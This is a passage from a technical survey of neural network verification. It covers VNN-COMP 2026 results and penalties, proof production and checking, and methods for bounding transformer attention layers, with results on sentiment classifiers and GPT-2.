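Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that closes this gap. They expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier can follow exactly, with the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

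Deep learning compilers can also introduce differences. They make a network faster by merging or reordering its operations, which can change how results are rounded and sometimes which class the network predicts. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies small random changes to an input and compares the predictions of the original and compiled networks. It then uses a statistical test to decide whether they disagree on at most one in 1,000 such changes. In 840 checks, the test accepted this limit 817 times, rejected it 4 times and was inconclusive 19 times.

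An accepted check is still weaker than a proof about every input. If the original network is provably robust around an image, the check supports only the claim that the compiled network gives the right label on at least 99.9% of random changes to that image. That claim has a small chance of being wrong, and an attacker wouldn't choose changes at random.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

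Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 received penalties in the regular track. Ladner and colleagues list them under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
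| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Act | 10 | 7 on shifted digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A tool loses points both for a false proof and for reporting a violation with a missing or invalid counterexample, and these figures combine the two errors. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples made them invalid. This fits the results, since Agate received no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark. The bug has since been fixed. SobolBox can give false proofs even when it works as designed, because it estimates the range of outputs from samples.

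Whether a counterexample is valid can depend on rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the requirements only to within a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version.

Under the 2026 rule, the submitted input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions and ignore the tool's reported output. If the output they compute breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that answered "proved". If it breaks the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the organisers can't use its answer to penalise other tools.

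Suppose the property is y > 0. An input that gives y = −0.2 refutes a proof of it. A tool earns points for finding an input that gives y = 0.00005, but that input doesn't refute a proof. An input that gives y = 0.2 is an incorrect counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this treatment is a compromise. The organisers' own run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a borderline counterexample might get a different verdict on another system.

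A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, Act returned "proved" for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so Act received the top score. All 200 answers may be true, but the benchmark is unlikely to expose false ones, because its designers had removed nearly all queries for which an attack could find a counterexample.

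Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers built with Claude Code, received no penalties. It settled 3,108 queries in the regular track, 1,947 of them with proofs. For most of these proofs, the lack of a penalty means only that no other tool found a counterexample. The evidence is stronger on SAT ReLU, whose designer built 50 queries with counterexamples and 50 without. Vibecheck returned counterexamples for 50 of these queries and proofs for the other 50.

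### Checking the bounding rules

Checking the rules that a verifier uses to bound each layer can catch errors. Researchers usually prove by hand that these rules are sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProveSound, a tool that automates this. A developer writes the rules in a small special-purpose language, and an SMT solver looks for values for which they would give a wrong bound.

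For the upper line on an unstable ReLU, this amounts to asking whether any numbers l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u satisfy

max(z, 0) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

If there are none, the rule is valid for every unstable neuron in every network. ProveSound can also check rules that refer to neurons in several earlier layers. It represents the relevant part of an arbitrary network symbolically, so one check covers networks of any size.

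ProveSound checks the mathematical rule but not the code that implements it. A correct rule for average pooling could have passed the check while auto_LiRPA applied it wrongly. The check also treats the bounds as real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding errors.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce evidence for each "proved" answer, which a much simpler program can then check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and normally provide no evidence for these answers. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed a method for the verifier Marabou that records a proof as a tree of cases, with a contradiction at the end of each branch.

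The earlier example f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) has a very short proof of this kind. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two neurons. In the case x ≥ 0, a counterexample would have to satisfy

- 0.25 − y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, because it breaks the property
- y₁ − x ≤ 0, because the first neuron outputs x
- 2x − y₂ ≤ 0, because a ReLU's output is never below its input
- −x ≤ 0, because x is at least 0.

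Adding the four inequalities gives 0.25 ≤ 0, which is impossible. In the case x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero, so y₁ ≤ 0. The second neuron's output is never negative, so −y₂ ≤ 0. Adding these to the first inequality in the list gives 0.25 ≤ 0 again. Since the two cases cover every x, there is no counterexample.

In larger proofs, the verifier also records what number to multiply each inequality by before adding them. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then does the multiplications and additions. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof. If rounding led the verifier to a false contradiction, the inequalities won't add up to a contradiction, and the user gets a warning.

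The main drawback of proofs is their size, since a proof may need an entry for every case in the search, while a counterexample is a single input. Isac and colleagues note that a method that always gave reasonably short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, which would settle a major open problem in computer science. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that recording proofs takes a lot of memory and slows verifiers down by forcing them to turn off some of their optimisations. It proposes proving the property for a simplified network and also proving that the result carries over to the original.

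Removing unnecessary steps from proofs also makes them faster to check. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal for the competition.

The proof checker must be correct too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a verifier produces proofs, only the checker needs to be verified, and it is far smaller than the verifier. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a separate version in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Users can choose slower data structures that have been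 proved correct, or save time by accepting some parts of a proof without checking them.

Even a checked proof applies only to the network as computed with exact real numbers. To cover a deployed copy, the verifier would also have to account for the precision, rounding and order of operations of the system that runs it.

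## How verifiers bound a transformer's attention layers

Transformers are the networks behind language models such as BERT and GPT. An ordinary layer multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights, and linear bounds and zonotopes can represent this operation exactly. A transformer also multiplies varying quantities by each other, and verifiers have to relax each of these products.

### Self-attention and its hard steps

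A transformer's input is a sequence of n vectors. In a language model, each vector is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or part of a word. A common robustness property allows one word's embedding to move by up to ε and requires the classifier's label to stay the same.

For each position in the sequence, a self-attention layer uses fixed weights to compute three vectors: a query, a key and a value. (These queries have nothing to do with verification queries.) If the rows of Q, K and V hold these vectors, the layer's output is

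softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. For position i, the layer does the following:

1. It scores every position j: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d.
2. It turns the scores into attention weights with softmax: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).
3. It averages the values: oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ.

Steps 1 and 3 multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and step 2 divides one such quantity by another. Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply around each attention layer, also involves such a division, because it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation.

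Suppose a query and a key both equal a number q in [−1, 1]. Their product q·q lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it uses only the two ranges, so it allows the query to be −1 while the key is 1, even though they are always equal.

Suppose softmax is applied to two scores, s₁ and s₂, each in [−1, 1]. The first attention weight equals 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), and s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2, so the weight lies between about 0.119 and 0.881. The second weight has the same range. If a verifier keeps only these two ranges, the weights can add up to anything from 0.238 to 1.762, although their sum is always 1. When both values are 10, the layer always outputs 10, but the verifier can only bound the output between 2.38 and 17.62.

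The result is even worse if the verifier applies interval arithmetic to each operation inside softmax. The two exponentials lie in [0.368, 2.718] and their sum in [0.736, 5.437]. Dividing the first range by the second gives [0.068, 3.69], so the bounds allow a single attention weight to exceed 1.

Layer normalisation has the same problem. If the vector is (x, −x) with x between 0.1 and 1, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is x, so the output is always (1, −1). (Real layers add a small constant before dividing, which changes this slightly.) Dividing the range [0.1, 1] by itself gives [0.1, 10] for the first entry, because the calculation treats the numerator and denominator as independent.

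### Linear bounds

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for transformers. The method extends CROWN's linear bounds to products of two varying quantities.

Suppose x lies in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂]. Neither x − l₁ nor y − l₂ is ever negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on xy, and doing the same with (x − l₁)(u₂ − y) gives an upper bound:

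xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂

Each right-hand side is a plane, so the verifier can substitute it like any other linear bound. Shi and colleagues prove that no other linear bounds have a smaller average gap to xy over the box than these planes.

For softmax, the method bounds each exponential above and below with lines, adds up these bounds, and bounds the reciprocal of the sum with lines too. It then uses the planes again to bound the product of each exponential and the reciprocal, and a third time to bound the products of the attention weights and the values. Only the sums and the multiplications by fixed weights are exact.

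A small average gap doesn't guarantee a good bound. For q·q, the upper plane is the constant 1, which is exact. The lower plane is −2q − 1, which falls to −3 at q = 1, worse than the interval bound of −1. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes had the same weakness in the earlier ReLU example. But planes preserve how each quantity depends on the input, which intervals discard, and this matters more as the network gets deeper. On classifiers of Yelp reviews, the average radius that Shi and colleagues could certify with intervals fell from 0.0003 with one layer to less than 0.000000001 with three.

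Attention also slows backward substitution. Every output position depends on every input position, so the verifier has to store coefficients for every pair of positions as well as every pair of steps in the network. For a network with m steps and an input with n positions, the number of coefficient matrices grows with m²n². Shi and colleagues reduce this growth to m²n by going forwards through the attention layers, where they write each bound directly in terms of the perturbed words, and backwards through the rest. Doubling the length of the sentence then doubles the number of matrices instead of quadrupling it, as long as only a few words can change.

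They compared the three options on a small Yelp classifier, with changes to one word measured by ℓ₂ distance, the ordinary straight-line distance:

| Direction | Time | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 12.4 s | 0.599 |
| Backwards only | 140.4 s | 0.947 |
| Combined | 26.0 s | 0.946 |

The combined method gives up almost no precision here and takes less than a fifth of the time of the backward method.

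Its bounds still weaken quickly with depth. Shi and colleagues found an upper limit on the certified radius by searching the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label. On the full-sized Yelp classifiers, the average certified radius was 48% of that limit with one layer, 14% with two and 7% with three. The limit stayed about the same, so the falling percentages mostly reflect smaller certified radii.

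Standard transformers divide by the standard deviation in layer normalisation. Shi and colleagues removed this division from the networks they verified, because this made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same. A proof about such a network does not apply to a network that keeps the division.

### Choosing between planes

The lower plane in the previous subsection isn't the only good one. Since (u₁ − x)(u₂ − y) is never negative either,

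xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂.

For q·q, this second plane is 2q − 1. It is close to the true value where the first plane is far from it, and vice versa. The larger of the two planes at each point is 2|q| − 1, which never falls below −1. But this combined bound has a bend, and the number of planes would grow exponentially if the verifier kept both for every product.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, solve this by writing the bend as a ReLU. If P₁ and P₂ are the two lower planes, the larger one is

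P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁).

This ReLU is not a neuron in the network, but the verifier can relax it in the same way. A lower line with slope α, for any α between 0 and 1, turns the expression into

(1 − α)P₁ + αP₂

which is a single plane again and a valid bound. With α = 0, it is the plane that Shi and colleagues use. The upper planes work similarly.

In the example, the mixed plane is (4α − 2)q − 1, and its minimum is −1 − |4α − 2|. Setting α = 0.5 raises the minimum to −1, from −3 for either original plane.

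The method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The first, r-BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 with a rule based on the range of the ReLU's input, so it would still give −3 here. The second, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the α values by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with its slopes, and stops when the bound on the margin becomes positive. Neither version can give a lower bound above −1 for q·q. Any linear lower bound on xy must be at most −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it is also at most −1 at their midpoint (0, 0), where q is 0. To prove that q·q is never negative, the verifier would have to account for both factors being the same number.

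Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, derive the same family of mixed planes in a different way. They note that every mixture has the same average gap to xy, so the average gap can't show which one to use. The gap that matters is at the input where the network's margin is smallest, which isn't known in advance, so they too adjust the mixture to improve the final bound. Their second method starts from a curved lower bound whose average gap is a third smaller than that of any plane. The verifier then uses a plane that touches this curved surface and chooses the point of contact by gradient steps.

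The optimised version of BuFFeT takes much longer to run. These are average times to search for the largest certifiable radius, on classifiers trained on SST, a collection of film-review sentences:

| Layers | Method of Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.77 s |
| 2 | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 14.70 s |
| 3 | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 101.72 s |
| 6 | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |

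o-BuFFeT needs many gradient steps, each of which takes about as long as one run of the older method. Going from one layer to six multiplies the time by about 170 to 190 for both methods, well above the factor of 36 expected if time grew only with the square of the number of layers. Liu and colleagues found that the extra time helped most on deeper networks, where o-BuFFeT certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's. It did worse than the older method on only one task in the main comparison. Like Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used layer normalisation without the variance calculation.

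### Zonotopes for attention

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that carries a zonotope forwards through the network.

The unknowns in an ordinary zonotope range independently from −1 to 1, which suits a box but not an ℓ₂ ball, the set of all points within a given straight-line distance of a centre. For an embedding with 256 numbers, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes add unknowns that share a limit, such as their squares summing to at most 1, so they can represent ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls exactly at the start of the analysis. DeepT can also handle changes in which each word may be replaced by any of its synonyms.

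To see how zonotopes deal with products, write two quantities as c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ and d + h₁e₁ + h₂e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the unknowns. Their product is

cd + (terms with one unknown) + g₁h₁e₁² + g₂h₂e₂² + (g₁h₂ + g₂h₁)e₁e₂.

The first two parts already have the right form, so they are exact, but the verifier has to relax the rest. It can bound the whole remainder between −(|g₁| + |g₂|)(|h₁| + |h₂|) and (|g₁| + |g₂|)(|h₁| + |h₂|), which takes little computation. Bounding the terms one by one, using the fact that squares are never negative, is more precise, but the number of terms grows with the square of the number of unknowns.

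In the q·q example, q is a single unknown e between −1 and 1, so the product is e². The faster method bounds the product by [−1, 1], while the more precise method gives its true range, [0, 1]. A zonotope makes the tighter bound possible because it records that the query and the key contain the same unknown.

Shared unknowns also help with softmax. The first attention weight can be written as

a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁))

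which requires relaxing only exponentials and one reciprocal, with no product of varying quantities. If two scores are both equal to the same unknown e, their difference is exactly 0 and each weight is exactly 0.5. The separate ranges for the scores would allow anything from 0.119 to 0.881.

Relaxing each weight still introduces errors, so the expressions for the weights may no longer add up to 1. DeepT therefore adds the constraint that they must, which excludes some combinations of the unknowns. In the earlier example where both values are 10, this constraint alone is enough to show that the output is 10.

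Each relaxation adds new unknowns, so a deep network on a long sentence would soon have too many to store. DeepT periodically reduces their number. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (discussed below) lists this step and the sum constraint among DeepT's main techniques. Replacing several unknowns with one keeps the bounds valid but loses some of the links between quantities, so the user has to balance precision against memory use. According to the notes that accompany the *DeepT* code, the fast version needs a graphics processor with 11 GB of memory, and reproducing all of the experiments needs one with 24 GB. Huang and colleagues describe DeepT as notably more efficient than backward propagation.

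### Solving the softmax step exactly

The methods above all relax softmax before accounting for how the rest of the network uses the attention weights. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improves the relaxation by enclosing softmax between curved surfaces. In its experiments, using planes that touch those surfaces as bounds verified more images than the earlier linear bounds did.

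Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, avoid relaxing this step at all. They start from the point where a verifier has already found a range for every score and a coefficient cⱼ for every position, which measures how much attention to that position raises the margin. The remaining problem is to find the smallest possible value of

c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ

when each score can be anywhere in its range.

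This sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising one score always shifts the average towards that position's coefficient, however far the score moves, so the average is smallest when every score is at the top or bottom of its range. Scores with coefficients below that smallest average should be as high as possible, and those with coefficients above it as low as possible. The verifier doesn't know this average beforehand, but once it sorts the coefficients, it only has to find where "high" changes to "low". For 49 positions, that leaves 50 candidates to check instead of 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. For n positions, the computation grows with n log n, only slightly faster than n.

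Take two scores in [−1, 1] again, with coefficients 1 and 3. If both scores are 1 or both are −1, the weights are equal and the average is 2. If the first is 1 and the second is −1, the average is 0.881 × 1 + 0.119 × 3, or about 1.24, which is the true minimum over these ranges. A verifier that bounds the weights separately would get a lower bound of 0.119 × 1 + 0.119 × 3, or about 0.48.

No sound method can get a better bound from the same score ranges and coefficients, but the ranges don't record how the scores depend on each other. If the two scores are always equal, the weights are always 0.5 and the true minimum is 2, yet the exact minimum over the box is still 1.24. A zonotope could keep this dependence by expressing both scores in terms of shared unknowns. That would remove error caused by treating the scores as independent, which computing softmax exactly does not address.

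Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list other errors that remain. The coefficients are only lower bounds, because the values vary too. The verifier also minimises each position's average separately, although there may be no single input that is the worst case for all of them. The layers after attention need their own relaxations. To limit these losses, the full version of the method also computes an ordinary CROWN bound on each margin and keeps whichever bound is higher.

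Most of the running time goes into computing the ranges and coefficients, and the softmax step takes a negligible share. On selected small attention blocks, the verifier took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per query, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN. All the experiments used networks with a single attention block, so they don't show whether the method stays precise over many layers.

### Larger language models

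Memory is one obstacle to running these methods on larger models. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard implementations of CROWN and α-CROWN must fit all of the network's weights and relaxation coefficients on one processor. They divide this data among several processors using two techniques from the training of large models. This allows the verifier to handle bigger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

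Zonotopes remain a common choice for language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses them to verify fairness and safety properties, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the zonotope verifier CORA. CORA replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation and adds an interval that covers the error.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, by building zonotopes from the model's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Computing this table for all 50,257 words and word parts in the vocabulary would take too long, so the method computes it for a smaller set of outputs. The guarantee depends on the error allowance being large enough, so the method multiplies it by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 led to some false certificates, while a factor of 2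 led to none in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a small version of BERT. At one radius, however, the factor of 2 lowered the share of certified GPT-2 predictions from 54% to 40%.

If the safety factor is based on tests like these, the certificates are not proofs in the sense used for the other methods. The 450 tests covered 150 distinct samples at three radii each. Even if those samples were drawn at random, finding no failures would only suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2% of such samples have a false certificate. The tests could also have missed some false certificates among the samples they covered.

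### Why these verifiers are usually incomplete

Like plain CROWN, the original method of Shi and colleagues makes a single pass, so it cannot refine a bound that is too loose. Optimising the planes can tighten the bound, but only to the tightest that a single set of planes can prove, as with q·q.

Splitting the query removes some of the errors in a transformer's bounds completely, as it does for ReLU networks. If q lies in [-1, 1] and the verifier splits that range at 0, interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1] for q·q on both sides. But softmax is curved everywhere, so finitely many linear pieces can't describe it exactly. Mixed-integer linear programming can therefore represent a ReLU exactly, but not softmax. Even after both score ranges are cut in half, separate bounds on the two attention weights allow their sum to be anywhere from 0.538 to 1.462, although the true sum is always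 1. More splits bring these limits closer to 1 but never reach it.

Splitting would still settle any query whose smallest margin isn't zero, for the same reason as with other smooth networks, but the number of pieces can be enormous. Halving the range of every number in a single 256-number embedding produces 2²⁵⁶ pieces, or about 10⁷⁷. A verifier can instead split quantities inside the network, but there are even more of those. In the larger networks that Shi and colleagues tested, each attention layer performs more than 500,000 multiplications of varying quantities for a 32-word sentence. Branch and bound doesn't need to split all of these quantities, but it has to choose which ones to split.

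According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN already supports transformers and includes GenBaB, but it is slow. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran a branch-and-bound version of the verifier on small attention blocks with a limit of 600 seconds per query, and it averaged 268 to 395 seconds. In one setting with only four positions, it certified 50.0% of the instances, while their single-pass method certified 62.5% in a fraction of a second each.

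Changing the network can also make exact verification possible. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) studies transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function whose weights also add up to 1. The products in attention remain, so the problem has quadratic constraints, but a solver can compute exactly the smallest input change that alters the label. This works on small networks. Huang and colleagues say that exact methods do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT, a limit of today's tools and computing budgets that does not prove complete verification of transformers is impossible.

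## What transformer verifiers have certified

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's properties about it. The same tool proved 61.5% of the properties in the vision transformer benchmark, whose networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties were easier to prove because they allow only one pixel to change. Even so, published proofs about transformers mostly concern very small networks, very small changes to the input, or both.

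### The vision transformer benchmark

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Ladner and colleagues describe two such networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, each with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and three attention heads per layer. One has two layers, uses 4 patches per image and labels 59.78% of unaltered test images correctly. The other has three layers, uses 16 patches and labels 62.21% correctly.

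The designers made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation, which a verifier cannot represent exactly, with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds a constant, so a verifier can represent it exactly.

There are 100 queries for each network. Each query lets every pixel change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. No tool found a counterexample to any query.

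| Tool | Proofs out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Act | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| N2v | 20 |

Act's result deserves some caution because, as explained earlier, this benchmark is unlikely to expose false proofs. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are a more reliable guide to what current tools can do.

Like scores on other competition benchmarks, these are not certified accuracies, because the designers filtered the images before choosing the queries. They removed every image for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a method like plain CROWN could easily verify. α,β-CROWN's 61.5% is slightly higher than the two networks' average accuracy on unaltered images, 61.0%, which is an upper limit on their average certified accuracy.

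The same benchmark score can go with different certified accuracies. Suppose a network labels 600 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack breaks 100 of these, CROWN proves some of the other 500, and a stronger verifier proves 60% of the rest, so the benchmark score is 60%. If CROWN proves 400, the stronger verifier proves 60 more, and certified accuracy is 46%. If CROWN proves only 100, the stronger verifier proves 240 more, and certified accuracy is 34%.

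Another competition benchmark includes much larger vision transformers. Its eight networks, some of them convolutional, have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Each generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

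These networks have only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that control the scenery, and each query restricts them to small ranges. Halving all five ranges produces 32 pieces, while halving the range of every number in a CIFAR-10 photograph produces 2³⁰⁷² pieces. A large transformer can therefore be easier to verify than a small one if its input can vary in only a few ways.

### The same networks with a better verifier

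Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi showed that certified accuracy can rise while the networks stay the same. They verified small image classifiers, each with one attention block, first with CROWN and then with a hybrid that also uses Vertex-Softmax, their exact method for the softmax step. For each row below, they trained five networks from different random seeds and verified each on the first 100 test images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the CIFAR-10 images are also in greyscale.

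| Images and ε | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified, CROWN | Certified, hybrid | Mean bound, CROWN | Mean bound, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.01 | 70.8% | 45.6% | 48.4% | 1.153 | 1.368 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.02 | 70.8% | 5.6% | 14.0% | −7.784 | −1.382 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.03 | 70.8% | 0.0% | 5.8% | −38.191 | −4.583 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 34.6% | 12.6% | 15.0% | −0.280 | −0.098 |
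| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 34.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% | −6.041 | −1.520 |

The last two columns give the average lower bound on the margin, over images that the network labels correctly.

At ε = 0.02 on Fashion-MNIST, the new verifier increased the number of images proved robust from 28 to 70 out of 500. The 42 additional images were already robust, but CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove it. The new proofs narrowed the possible range of robust accuracy on the 500 images from 5.6–70.8% to 14.0–70.8%. A good attack might have given a user more information by lowering the upper end.

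The average bound improved far more than the number of certified images. At ε = 0.03, the average bound rose by more than 33, but certified accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. An image is certified only if its bound is positive, so raising a bound from −10 to −2 leaves the image undecided. At ε = 0.01, CROWN already certified most of the images that either method could certify.

The number of classes matters a great deal too. In a separate test on handwritten digits with ε = 0.03, Vertex-Softmax raised the certified share from 20.3% to 77.8% on networks that only had to tell 0 from 1. With all ten digits, it raised the share from 0.1% to 1.2%. (These are shares of correctly labelled images, so they look somewhat better than the accuracies in the table would.)

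Longer sequences also make certification harder. In tests on artificial attention problems at ε = 0.02, Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0% of cases with 4 positions, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. From 4 positions to 128, the average bound fell by 0.33, while the average margin that attacks could reach fell by 0.24, from about 0.25 to 0.01. Most of the fall in the average bound therefore came from smaller margins in the longer problems, and only about a quarter came from looser bounds.

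### Sentiment classifiers and GPT-2

Research on text has mostly used sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative. Shi and colleagues evaluated their 2020 verifier by the largest radius it could certify around a word's embedding. Bonaert and colleagues followed with DeepT in 2021, and most later work on text also reports certified radii.

Liu and colleagues compared their verifier BuFFeT with the 2020 method on ten classifiers, using 140 queries for each. Eight were standard transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers and 12 attention heads. TinyBERT labelled 80.9% of film-review sentences and 91.5% of Yelp reviews correctly. In each query, one word's embedding could change by up to ε, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to its numbers.

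On one-layer networks, the verifiers certified similar radii. The 3.6-fold improvement mentioned earlier came from the optimised version of BuFFeT on six-layer networks. The quicker rule-based version reached 1.8 times the older method's radius on those networks. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7-fold. These figures are best cases, not averages. The optimised version averaged 281 seconds per TinyBERT query on film reviews and 175 seconds on Yelp, compared with 4.3 and 2.3 seconds for the older method.

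Liu and colleagues also tracked the bound on the margin over 1,000 optimisation steps for three Yelp queries. In one, BuFFeT's bound became positive after about 100 steps but didn't overtake the older method's until about step 600. In another, the older method's bound was negative, and BuFFeT's became positive only after about 800 steps. A user who stopped at step 700 would have had to report "unknown" for a property that about 100 more steps would have proved.

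A larger certified radius from a better verifier is a real improvement when the network is the same. Comparing radii between networks is much less informative. If someone doubles every number in a model's embedding table and adds a step that immediately halves them, the model labels every sentence as before, but every certified radius doubles.

The GPT-2 results are for a much larger model but cover less of its behaviour. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose certificates about predictions were discussed in the previous section, also tests individual attention heads. In GPT-2's second layer, its zonotope method certified 47.9% of 480 queries at ε = 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. The queries come from only five inputs, each eight words or word parts long, with one query for every head and position. Building the zonotope for one input took 6,144 backward passes through the model.

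These certificates cover attention in the second of twelve layers, so they guarantee nothing about the word that GPT-2 predicts. They also use the Jacobian-based construction described earlier, which needs a large enough allowance for error. CROWN did worse than plain intervals in the first layer, although it did better on small models. The earlier example of a query multiplied by an equal key shows how this can happen: the plane gave a lower bound of −3, while the interval gave −1.

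Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that work on large language models has moved towards other kinds of guarantee. Some methods estimate how often a model fails on prompts drawn from a given distribution. Others monitor a model while it runs and block actions that break explicit rules. Both can be useful, but neither proves that a property of the network's output holds for every input in a set.

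### What a ball around a word contains

For an image, every point in the box is another image, ignoring the rounding of pixel values. But a text model has embeddings only for the words or word parts in its vocabulary, and the points between them don't correspond to any text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words, so a certificate for it may have limited practical value.

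In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "good" is at (0, 0), "bad" is at (0, 2) and "great" is at (3, 0). A valid proof for every point within 1 of "good" covers infinitely many vectors, but "good" is the only word among them. The radius must be at least 3 to include "great", and the ball then also includes "bad". A sensible classifier should change its label for "bad", so the larger property should be false, and no radius gives the user a guarantee that covers "great" but not "bad".

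Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but they aren't guaranteed to place words with similar meanings closer together than words with opposite meanings. Models learn embeddings partly from the words that appear near each word, and "good" and "bad" appear in many of the same sentences.

A ball around each word's embedding also leaves out most paraphrases. "I enjoyed every minute" and "There wasn't a dull moment" express much the same opinion in different words and at different lengths. If a verifier keeps the sentence's length fixed and only perturbs the embeddings, a certificate for the first sentence doesn't cover the second, even if the radius is large.

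Norm balls are more natural for continuous inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that their method also applies to sound and images, where small numerical changes can correspond to realistic noise.

### Word substitutions and character edits

One way to get closer to real text is to list the allowed replacements for each word and require that the label stay the same whichever ones an attacker picks. DeepT can handle such replacement sets.

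If only one word can change, no special verifier is necessary. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, running the classifier 30,000 times shows whether any substitution changes the prediction. It also tests the deployed network, including its rounding, instead of an idealised copy. Certificates for a single word are therefore less impressive than they may sound, unless they cover continuous changes.

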